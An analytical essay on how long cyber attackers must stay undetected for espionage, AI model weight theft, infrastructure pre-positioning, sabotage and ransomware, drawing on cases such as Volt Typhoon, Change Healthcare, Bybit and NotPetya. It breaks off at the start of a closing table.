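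Salt Typhoon stole information directly from well over a million Americans, and the FBI's Michael Machtinger presumes that China will hold the data "in perpetuity", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). Phone companies can't change who called whom in 2023. The operation therefore included two kinds of espionage. Listening to calls required continued access and unsuspecting targets, but the group needed neither to keep using call records it had already copied.

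### Secrets that survive discovery

Whether a stolen secret keeps its value depends on what the owner can do about the theft once they discover it. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, making the thief's copy useless. A government can revise a stolen negotiating position at any time before the talks end. But the owner of a stolen jet engine design can't make the thief's copy useless. The design will lose value as better engines appear, at much the same rate whether or not the owner knows about the theft.

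Stolen source code can stay useful after the theft is discovered, depending on how it is used. A competitor can learn from it for years. An intruder may instead search it for flaws to use against the software's customers, and Yoder and colleagues suggest this was one purpose of the BRICKSTORM thefts. Discovery threatens this second use, because the software's maker can look for the same flaws and fix them. When the network equipment maker F5 disclosed in October 2025 that a state-backed intruder had copied source code and information about unfixed flaws, it released a large set of fixes on the same day. Part of the stolen material was then much less useful against customers who installed the fixes.

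An AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, are closer to the engine design. Anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't switch the copy off. The thief needs to avoid eviction only until the copy is complete. Until then, the thief can tolerate little detection, because half of a model's weights are probably worth far less than half the value of the full set.

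The time needed to copy a model's weights depends on the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about as much as the intruder took from Capita. Copying it takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. The very fast defender in the simple model detects an intruder in half a day on average and evicts them within a quarter of an hour. Against that defender, the two-hour copy would succeed about 85% of the time and the nine-day copy about once in 100 million attempts. These figures leave out the time needed to reach the weights, but they show that a developer can make the theft depend far more on stealth by limiting outgoing data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast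 data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

An attacker can copy some of a model's abilities more slowly through a distillation attack, which Kutscher lists among the threats to AI companies. The attacker sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This requires working accounts throughout, so a developer who recognises the pattern can close them and stop the collection. The attacker can still train a model on the answers already collected, even if they are only half of those planned, whereas half a set of weights would not be useful in this way. Detection tolerance therefore grows gradually during distillation, but in a theft of weights most of it comes at the end.

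A thief who has copied a whole AI model may still have reasons to stay hidden. Discovery can lead to sanctions, or to better defences before the next model is ready. A thief who wants every new model needs either lasting access or a new way in each time, so the theft becomes ongoing collection.

### How much concealment each goal needs

Spies must stay hidden for months when the information they want does not yet exist or keeps changing. A spy who follows a government's deliberations, listens to officials' calls or tracks a dissident's movements needs continuing access and a target who behaves as usual. If defenders are slow to remove spies after discovering them, as happened with Salt Typhoon, the spies can keep their access, but the target may stop saying anything useful.

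A spy may need only hours to copy a finished design, a database of call records or a set of model weights, but finding and reaching the material first can take days or weeks in a well-run network. Once the copy is out, the operation resembles a smash-and-grab attack, because detecting the theft the next morning does little to reduce the copy's value.

Some goals fall between these two, because the owner can make the stolen information worthless only if it knows what was taken. Suppose an intelligence service has 200 informants and an intruder copies the files on five of them. If the service can identify the five, it can move them to safety. If it knows only that someone was in the system, it has to either withdraw all 200 and lose their work or leave five people in danger. The intruder can still succeed after the intrusion is discovered, as long as the service can't tell which files were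 copied, and missing logs may be enough to ensure that.

This kind of uncertainty helps a spy only when the owner would find it hard to act as if the worst had happened. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruder appeared from the traces to have extracted every password in a company's vault. A company in that position can replace them all without knowing which ones the intruder wanted.

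## Does access planted in infrastructure have to stay hidden until it is used?

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system now in order to disrupt it later. Keeping that access takes effort, and it is useful only if it still works when the attacker needs it. A state that can cut the power around an enemy's naval base may get nothing from that ability for years, and then need it on a particular day. If the power company evicts the intruder a few days earlier, the years of effort are wasted.

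Pre-positioning is most useful when breaking in takes longer than the warning the attacker will get. A government planning an invasion knows roughly when it will start and can have its hackers break in a few weeks ahead, but a government that fears a sudden crisis, such as a collision between warships, can't count on having those weeks.

This requires more stealth than spying, because a saboteur evicted after 11 months has nothing, while a spy keeps 11 months of email. In the simple model above, even an intruder ten times harder to detect than the ordinary one had only a 16% chance of still having access after a year, and would have about a one in 9,000 chance after five years. To have an even chance of lasting five years, an intruder would have to be about 13 times harder to detect than that.

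### How an attacker can manage with less stealth

Those figures assume that the attacker has one foothold, is evicted a day after detection, and never gets back in. Relaxing these assumptions changes the results a great deal. If an evicted attacker can return, the long-run chance of having access on any given day is the average stay divided by the sum of the average stay and the average absence. The ordinary intruder stays 21 days on average, so one who needs a week to return has access 21 days out of every 28.

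| Chance of having access on the day | Ordinary intruder | Ten times harder to detect |
|---|---|---|
| No return, eviction after a day, one year ahead | about 1 in 80 million | 16% |
| No return, eviction after six months, one year ahead | about 1 in 10,000 | 40% |
| Returns after 90 days on average | 19% | 69% |
| Returns after 7 days on average | 75% | 97% |

An ordinary intruder who needs 90 days to get back in gains slightly more from cutting that to a week than from becoming ten times harder to detect. Slow eviction also helps intruders, but it helps much less when defenders detect them quickly.

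Spare footholds work in a similar way. If any one of ten power companies will do, and the attacker has an independent 16% chance of keeping access to each for a year, the chance of still having access to at least one is 83%. Spare footholds don't help an attacker who needs the one port that supplies a particular base. They also help less if the discovery of one shows the other nine companies what to look for.

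### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case of pre-positioning is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of five countries first described in May 2023. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group's intrusions began in mid-2021, and Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

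Nine months later, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies, reported signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The American agencies now had high confidence that the group was preparing to move from office networks to the systems that control physical equipment.

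The agencies inferred this purpose from Volt Typhoon's behaviour, since nobody has publicly reported the group using its access to cause damage. Some victims were small organisations with little worth spying on. After stealing passwords, the intruders did little except learn about the network. In one confirmed case, they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

Even a quiet intruder has to maintain its access, because staff leave and passwords change. At one organisation Volt Typhoon probably copied the database of accounts and passwords from three servers over four years, and at another it did so twice in nine months. Each visit gave the defender a chance to notice, but a few visits in four years give far fewer chances than copying email every day. This may be how some footholds lasted five years, which the simple model makes very unlikely. The agencies did not report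 what share of the group's footholds lasted that long, so the average could be much shorter.

### The utility in Littleton

In November 2023, an FBI agent phoned Nick Lawler, the manager of a public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and told him that hackers had breached its network. The utility supplies electricity and water to about 15,000 people in two towns. Lawler told Jessica Lyons of The Register that he thought the call was a scam and hung up. When he called the FBI's Boston office to check, the same agent answered. The utility was one of 200 on the FBI's list.

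The intruders had entered through a firewall flaw. The manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor who maintained the utility's equipment still hadn't installed it in August 2023. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) dates the intrusion from February 2023, which makes the dwell time about nine months. MITRE's *Dark Reading: Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* gives more than 300 days undetected, but that figure better fits the time until the intruders were evicted than the time until the FBI called.

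Evicting the intruders took about another month, partly because federal investigators wanted to watch them first. The investigators installed their own sensors and asked the utility to leave the hole in the firewall open. Lawler agreed, though this made him more uneasy than anything before it, because the utility would be knowingly exposed if something went wrong. The intruders were out a week before Christmas. The utility then rebuilt its entire network in case a hidden way back in remained.

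The industrial security company Dragos found the intruders moving around close to the control systems. After nine months, they still had not gained operational control, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. MITRE credits this to the separation between the utility's office and control networks. If a crisis had broken out that November, Volt Typhoon would have had hidden access in Littleton but perhaps no way to turn off the lights or the water.

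Lawler still doesn't know why anyone would target Littleton, other than that "we had a hole and they found it". Tim Haugh, the former head of the NSA, told CBS News that the access had no economic or intelligence value and could only be useful in a crisis, when trouble at home would distract the United States. An attack on one small utility would distract the country very little, but access to 200 might let attackers cause a serious distraction even if they lost most of their footholds first.

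### What came back after the 2024 disruption

Volt Typhoon hid the origin of its traffic by routing it through a botnet, a network of hijacked routers in homes and small offices. In a court-authorised operation in early 2024, the FBI tricked the botnet into deleting the malicious software from hundreds of devices, according to Defense One's *How the FBI hamstrung a Chinese hacker group* (2024). The operation took away this means of hiding but did not remove the group from any utility it had already entered.

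The disguise soon returned in other forms. One part of the botnet mostly died out, but another grew to more than 1,500 devices, according to The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*. The group also relied more on a method it had been using since late 2023, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. The group links a few hijacked devices into a chain, uses it for about four hours and then dismantles it. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group can build a new chain in under two minutes, and quotes Lumen's lead researcher as saying that "there isn't one network to take down".

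Replacing the disguise takes two minutes, and getting back into a utility presumably takes much longer. But the group used these chains to exploit new flaws, including some the manufacturers didn't know about, and Lumen has notified hundreds of victims. Sources told DiMolfetta that Energy Department facilities and utilities were among those affected (*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026).

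American officials had sounded much more confident in mid-2025. Kristina Walter of the NSA said "they really failed" about Volt Typhoon, because the group had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time and the agencies had taught companies how to find it. Brett Leatherman of the FBI added that publicity had forced the hackers to give up old methods, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. Walter gave no figures, and Lumen says Silent Train had been running for well over a year by then. The agencies may well have closed many old footholds while the group was opening new ones.

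The official position since then is less clear. The 2025 edition of the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment described Volt Typhoon as a campaign to pre-position access, MeriTalk reported, but the 2026 edition does not name the group, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. That omission is weak evidence that the danger has passed. In April 2026, CISA and its foreign partners again listed Volt Typhoon among the groups that use networks of hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Lumen's findings, published six months later, are more detailed, though Lumen cautions that they are not a full count of the group's activity.

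### Sabotage that attackers carried out

Since Volt Typhoon has not used its access, the evidence on how hidden access turns into damage has to come from other attackers.

On 23 December 2015, hackers working for Russian military intelligence opened circuit breakers at dozens of Ukrainian substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had entered the power companies' office networks through malicious email attachments at least six months earlier, and the companies did not notice until the attack began. Some operators watched the cursors on their screens move and open the breakers. Seeing this didn't help them much, because the attackers needed only minutes and also disabled the equipment that let staff control the substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

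About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of the satellite company Viasat's modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They had got into the network that managed the modems and used it to send the disabling commands. Viasat's public account from March 2022 does not say when the attackers first got in, so they may have had access for months or only for hours. Customers noticed when their connections failed. A Ukrainian official first reported a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had mainly used other links.

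The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 allow a closer comparison, because attackers struck several sites on the same morning after very different preparation. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant with nearly half a million heating customers. At some of the farms, the attackers had changed computer settings three weeks earlier, apparently without anyone noticing. That morning they damaged the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operators. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity.

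The first suspicious activity at the large heat plant dates from March 2025. Security software flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords early on, but intruders were active there again late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that these were the same intruders. In December they sent out a wiper, a program that destroys data, and the plant's security software stopped it on more than 100 machines when it began to alter files placed there to detect tampering. A modified version failed the same day. If one attacker was responsible throughout, up to nine months of access ended in a largely failed attack because the attacker could not hide the final step.

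The intrusion at a second, smaller heat plant was much shorter and had a worse outcome. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers from a wind farm through a private mobile network to this plant, where they began exploring on 18 December. Eleven days later they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff started repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network, and customers did not lose heat. Staff at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance, so they did not recognise the attack even after the turbine had stopped.

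The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that Poland formally blamed Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, and that a minister had earlier said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. According to CERT Polska's analysis, losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid. The minister probably had the large heat plant in mind, since it has almost 500,000 customers.

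In these cases, longer access did not reliably lead to more damage. The attackers had to stay unnoticed until they struck, but at the small Polish plant that meant 11 days. An attacker who can choose the date and get in that quickly has little reason to hold access for five years.

### Stuxnet and damage that needs misunderstanding

The attackers of Ukraine's power grid no longer needed secrecy once they had opened the breakers, but Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had to stay hidden for as long as the damage went on. Roughly once a month, it changed the speed of the centrifuges for less than an hour while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The machines wore out and broke, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010, according to outside estimates.

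The engineers could see that centrifuges were failing, but they didn't know why. As long as they suspected bad parts or their own mistakes, they kept installing new machines for the worm to damage. Once they understood the cause, they could clean the computers to prevent further damage. Greater stealth therefore allows more damage, just as it lets a spy collect more information. The German engineer Ralph Langner argued in 2013 that the attackers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but chose slow wear because it was harder to recognise.

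### Speed, intensity and control

Attackers with months of access often achieve only a few hours' disruption. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that the speed, intensity and control of cyber operations are negatively correlated, so an attacker who improves one tends to lose some of the others. The attacker is secretly using someone else's system, which takes time to learn, and hurrying leads to mistakes. A bigger effect involves more machines, which makes it harder for the attacker to predict and easier for defenders to notice in advance.

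The cases above fit this fairly well. At the small Polish plant, the attackers failed to reach some of the motor controls because they tried the wrong port, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. The Viasat attack was fast and broad, but it also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which the attackers probably did not intend. Stuxnet's makers had far more control over the effect, but the work took years and the damage was slow.

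Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, concludes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Pre-positioning gets around the problem of urgency, because the attacker does the slow work in peacetime and can then act quickly in a crisis. But the attacker then has to stay hidden, or keep getting back in, for years. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer's main evidence also comes from Russia's conflict with Ukraine, and attackers with more time or skill might do better.

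### Can discovered access still be a threat?

A state that has planted access in an enemy's infrastructure may benefit if the enemy knows about it, because the threat could deter the enemy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, had linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation understood them as an admission and a warning. Schneier on Security titled its post *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. China publicly denies hacking American infrastructure.

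Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, reads China's intentions the same way. He told CBS News that China wants to be able to tell the United States, "We know where you're at. Don't mess with us." On this view, Volt Typhoon could be useful to China without disrupting any infrastructure, and its exposure in 2023 may even have helped China.

A defender warned by such a threat can remove the access. If China named the Littleton utility to prove it had access, the utility could fix the firewall and shut the intruders out, as it did within about a month of the FBI's call. If China named no targets, American officials would have to guess how much access it had. An article in War on the Rocks also questions whether cyber operations are a costly enough signal to coerce anyone, and notes that players in experiments and simulations rarely escalate over cyber acts alone.

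A vague threat still has some force if the defender can't be sure of finding everything. Haugh told CBS News that getting an intruder out of a network takes much more effort than keeping one out, and the telephone companies' long struggle with Salt Typhoon supports this. A state can also threaten to break in again instead of relying on any particular foothold. Hackers entered a Polish plant and stopped its turbine within 11 days, so American officials have reason to take that threat seriously even if they have just cleaned every network on the FBI's list.

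## How much detection can ransomware, fast theft and sabotage survive?

A ransomware attack can succeed despite late detection, but not despite an early, effective response. The gang announces the attack anyway once it has locked the files, but it may get nothing if the victim evicts it two days before then.

### What detection costs a ransomware gang

A ransomware attack on a hospital typically starts with one infected computer or one stolen password. If staff clean the computer or change the password within a few hours, the hospital loses almost nothing. The gang doesn't lose much either, since it can try another hospital.

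The intruders then look for administrators' rights. In many organisations these come from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to what. Intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to reach it in the 661 incidents Sophos reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). Victims took a median of three days to detect the attack, so most intruders had probably reached Active Directory well before anyone noticed. Intruders with this access are harder to evict because they can create new accounts, but they still have nothing to hold to ransom.

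Once the gang has copied patient records, evicting it can't undo the theft but can still keep the hospital running. Detection during encryption saves only the machines the ransomware hasn't reached, and the gang leaves a ransom note afterward. When the software company Splunk tested ten types of ransomware in 2022, the median one took 43 minutes to encrypt nearly 100,000 files, and the fastest took less than six minutes. Mandiant reports that some gangs now encrypt the storage beneath a hypervisor, which locks every virtual server on the machine at once.

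The response has to be effective as well as early. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Defenders stopped 41% of the attacks before encryption, and the gangs encrypted data in 56%. In 61% of the attacks, the victim's firewall detected the attack before the gang set off the ransomware, yet the gang still encrypted data in half of those cases. Gangs encrypted data in 65% of cases when the firewall detected the attack only afterwards, and in 71% when it never did.

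If every victim had done as well as those with an early firewall warning, the overall encryption rate would have fallen only from 56% to 50%. Even that may overstate the firewalls' effect, because organisations with good firewalls probably have better security staff too. A warning also doesn't stop an attack by itself, and the attack on Capita continued after an alert eight minutes in.

Only 5% of cases at Arctic Wolf, a security company that responds to break-ins, were intrusions that defenders contained before the ransomware ran, far below Sophos's 41%. But the 5% is a share of all its cases, including email fraud, and an organisation that stops an attack by itself has little reason to call Arctic Wolf. Sophos's figure relies on managers' own accounts and may include attacks that failed at the first infected computer. Neither figure measures how often defenders stop a gang that already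 has administrators' rights.

### Nine days inside Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that criminals broke into Change Healthcare's systems on 12 February 2024 with stolen login details. They used a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity.

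The intruders gained higher privileges and reached the Active Directory server. From 17 to 20 February they copied health data, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. They set off the ransomware on the morning of 21 February, and the company detected it that day.

The gang had the nine days without an effective response that it needed to steal the data and disrupt the services. Evicting the intruders by 16 February would have prevented both. Pharmacies across the country could still have processed claims on the morning of 21 February if the intruders had been evicted the evening before, but by then it was too late to protect the data.

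Late detection still did some good. UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change's data centres at once, before it knew how the intruders had entered, and Witty said it had found no evidence that they spread to the rest of the group or to customers. But cutting the connections also shut down many systems that pharmacies and hospitals relied on. Witty defended the decision but called it extremely disruptive.

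By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. Payments recovered more slowly and were still at about 86% of their earlier level when Witty testified on 1 May. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, Healthcare Dive reports. That is about 140 times the $22 million ransom reported in IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*, so a gang's income is a poor guide to the harm it does.

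Witty said he had decided to pay to protect people's health information. But someone later posted 22 screenshots, apparently from the stolen files, on the dark web for about a week, and a second gang, RansomHub, said it had the data and demanded a separate payment. The company put the final number of people affected at about 192.7 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*. The claims system came back within weeks or months, but nobody can make the stolen records secret again.

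### Speed as a substitute for stealth

A gang that works quickly enough doesn't need to hide well, because it can finish before the victim responds. It can save time by starting from another group's break-in. Kutscher reports that 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025 began with an earlier break-in, twice the share in 2024. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

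The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, which took time. It now often works directly with the second group and installs that group's tools during the first infection. The second group then proceeds on its own timeline, so the 22 seconds are not the time to encryption.

The faster hand-off matters most to defenders who respond quickly. In 2022, a hospital that cleaned up an infection within four hours would usually have finished before the hand-off, so no dangerous group would have got in. In 2025, the same response would have been too late to prevent the hand-off, though probably still in time to prevent encryption. For a company like Capita, which took 58 hours to quarantine the first computer, the change makes no difference.

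Other stages have become faster too. CrowdStrike, another security company, measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the average fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 29 minutes in 2025. Palmer describes breakout time as the time until the attackers leave with what they came for, which would make attacks look much quicker than they are. Palo Alto Networks measured the time from first access to the theft of data, which was 72 minutes in its fastest cases, a quarter of the previous year's figure. Even against the very fast defender in the simple model, a 72-minute theft would succeed about 92% of the time.

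Ransomware attacks slowed by one measure in 2025. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) found that the average time from entry to ransomware rose from 17 to 20 hours, and describes a shift from smash-and-grab attacks to slower, stealthier ones. Huntress calls this a strategic choice by the gangs, which often steal data before they encrypt anything. This can be true even if intruders are also moving between machines faster, because an intruder can reach a second machine within half an hour and then spend the rest of the day looking for the backups and the most valuable files.

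The extra three hours make little difference to the gang at most organisations. A 20-hour attack succeeds against a victim that takes a day to respond, even if the victim detects it in the first minute. Against the very fast defender, the slower attack would be worthwhile only if it cut the hourly chance of detection by at least 15% or brought in a larger ransom.

Huntress also reports that in 21% of cases, signs of a threat to user accounts appeared 14 days before the attack. A victim that recognised them could have acted long before the 20 hours began.

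### Destroying the means of recovery

A gang can also make detection less useful by destroying what the victim needs to recover, which Mandiant calls recovery denial. Gangs delete backups, take over the systems that manage logins and attack the software that runs virtual machines. In some cases they changed administrators' passwords to lock out the people responding to the attack, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand-Off* (2026).

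If a hospital can restore its systems from backups in two days, a ransomware gang can keep it closed for only that long, and the hospital may refuse to pay. But if the gang has deleted the backups, the hospital faces weeks of rebuilding, even if staff notice the encryption within seconds. Locking out the staff also lengthens the response lag, which gives the gang more time to finish.

A ransomware gang has to destroy the victim's backups before the victim starts restoring from them, and usually before encryption. Deleting thousands of backup files is conspicuous, so a hospital that watches its backups closely gets one more chance to stop the attack. Destroying backups therefore reduces the gang's need for stealth after encryption but increases it just before.

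Gangs don't always stop victims from restoring their data from backups. Among the organisations Sophos surveyed whose data a gang had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and only 2% got no data back. About 48% paid and got data back, so some organisations used both methods. Recovery still cost an average of $1.7 million, not counting any ransom.

Recovering data can take much longer than victims expect. *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only four of more than 800 clients of the recovery company Fenix24 came close to their recovery targets of 24 to 48 hours. Companies that recover easily are less likely to need Fenix24, so the share among all victims is probably higher. Recovery can be slow even with good backups. Change Healthcare had backups from before the attack, but it restored them into a newly built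 environment, and at least two outside companies had to scan each service before it went live.

The median ransom demand made to large enterprises nearly doubled to $2 million, even though these companies recovered faster and used backups more often (Pogorelec, 2026, *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*).

### Data that nobody can recall

Some gangs skip encryption and threaten only to publish the data they have stolen. They can finish sooner because they don't need control of the whole network. Even in ransomware attacks, almost half of victims lose data before they detect the intrusion, according to *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

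The gang Clop does this on a large scale. It buys a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a product that many companies use to store or transfer files. It steals data from as many of those companies as it can before anyone notices, then sends each one a demand. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) counts five such campaigns since 2021. Coveware negotiates with extortionists for victims and bases its estimates on its own cases.

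| Product attacked | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid | Implied number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | not given | among the lowest | not given |

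Clop needs surprise much more than it needs concealment. If 100 companies each take 20 days on average to detect an intruder, the first detection will come after about five hours and, as with SolarWinds, that discovery could protect all the rest. Clop therefore has to steal their data quickly. It began the main MOVEit thefts on a holiday weekend in May 2023 and had the data by the time the software's maker released a fix four days later.

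Clop had apparently kept the flaw secret for much longer. The investigation firm Kroll found signs that the group was testing ways to exploit MOVEit in July 2021, almost two years before the thefts. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the method had high persistence and low stealth, which suits a single large attack. The Oracle campaign stayed hidden for longer once it began. Google found that the thefts had started by August 2025, and many victims found out only when Clop emailed them at the end of September.

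Several overlapping groups steal data under the name ShinyHunters, and they do it by deceiving people rather than by exploiting unknown software flaws. Their members phone employees, pretend to be from the IT department and talk them into granting access to cloud services where companies keep customer records. Calls like these started 23% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, and ComplexDiscovery attributes this mainly to ShinyHunters and another group, Scattered Spider.

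Google itself was a victim in June 2025. It said the thieves took data in the short time before it cut off their access. Most of the data was business contact information that was already public, so Google lost little, but even a quick response by a very capable defender came too late to prevent the theft. In some cases, the groups made their extortion demands months after the theft, when evicting them would have achieved nothing.

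Many victims have also realized that paying achieves little. Payment doesn't remove the legal duty to notify the people affected, and thieves have kept, leaked or reused data after promising to delete it. Coveware reports that few victims of the ShinyHunters thefts paid. Refusing to pay reduces the gangs' income but not the harm to people whose records they hold. Coveware expects gangs to respond by going back to encryption, which puts more pressure on victims. If they do, they will need more time inside each network, so stealth will matter more.

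### Bybit and the transfers nobody could reverse

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind. They had begun on 4 February by taking over the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to approve large transfers. On 19 February they altered Safe's website to behave differently for one Bybit wallet.

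Two days later, Bybit's staff approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer. Approving it gave the hackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it within minutes. They removed the altered code from Safe's website about two minutes after the approval.

Bybit noticed almost at once, and its chief executive, Ben Zhou, announced the theft the same day. The FBI named North Korea within a week. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so anyone could watch the thieves move the money between accounts. Bybit still recovered little of the money, because no bank or authority can reverse a completed transfer. On 4 March, Zhou said that investigators could still trace 77% of the money, had lost track of 20%, and had frozen 3%.

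A small part of the stolen funds was recovered because the operators of one of the tokens still controlled it. They paused withdrawals and got back about $43 million worth. Ordinary bank transfers offer more chances to stop or recover stolen money. In 2016, thieves ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. The New York Fed blocked most of the orders, and a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka came back after a bank questioned a spelling mistake. Another $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

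The Bybit thieves had to stay undetected at Safe for up to 17 days, including two days for the altered website, and needed no stealth after that. If Safe had discovered them on 20 February, they would have got nothing from Bybit. An alarm at Bybit a minute after the theft was of little use.

### Attacks that everyone notices

An attack can do a lot of harm even if its victims notice it immediately, as long as it spreads faster than they can respond. Two computer worms did this in 2017.

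WannaCry appeared on the morning of 12 May. It copied itself from one Windows computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything, encrypted the files and demanded $300 or more. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts and similar bodies in the English health service. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

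WannaCry used a publicly known flaw in Windows and did not rely on hidden access. Microsoft had released a fix for most versions of Windows two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

The worm also contained an off switch. Before doing anything else, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the address and registered it a little over seven hours after the outbreak began, without realizing at first that this would stop the worm. As far as anyone knows, the attackers hadn't planned to limit the attack this way, so it could easily have lasted longer. Computers with the fix were safe in any case.

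Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the damage at about $4 billion, while others suggested hundreds of millions. The British health department estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. About £19 million of that was for lost care, and nearly all the rest was for repairing and restoring computer systems in the following weeks. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

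NotPetya followed on 27 June. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used, and hidden a backdoor in its updates. They used it to release a worm that looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not recover the files. The worm exploited the same flaw as WannaCry and also used passwords collected from infected machines to reach computers that had the fix. According to *Wired*, it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

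No human could respond quickly enough to that. The shipping company Maersk lost its computer systems around the world and took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its staff found only one surviving copy of the data that controlled logins to its network, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to *Wired*. The government has not published the calculation. *Wired* also listed losses at six large companies totaling about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at Maersk. The rest would have to come from smaller victims and from companies that depended on the ones the worm hit. That is plausible, because Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without Borders*, found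 that the losses spread to the victims' customers and grew about fourfold. Multiplying $2.3 billion by four gives roughly $9 billion, so $10 billion is probably the right order of magnitude.

NotPetya could have done more damage. It spread mainly inside networks it had already entered, whereas WannaCry also scanned the whole internet for new victims. Most of the companies NotPetya hit therefore had an office in Ukraine or a connection to one. Companies that kept parts of their networks separate lost less, and those with backups the worm couldn't reach recovered sooner.

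The attack was obvious once it began, but the preparation for it could go unnoticed. The first M.E.Doc update with a backdoor dates from 14 April, ten weeks before the worm, and the last from 22 June, five days before it. Discovering the backdoor between those dates could have prevented the attack, or at least forced the hackers to find another way in.

### Undetected time and lasting harm

The table below ranks these attacks by how long the attackers needed to stay undetected, from shortest to longest. The times are rough estimates. For some attacks, only the length of the intrusion is known, and the attackers may have needed less time than that.

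| Attack | Undetected time needed | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | None | Mostly, with backups, but not the cancelled medical care |
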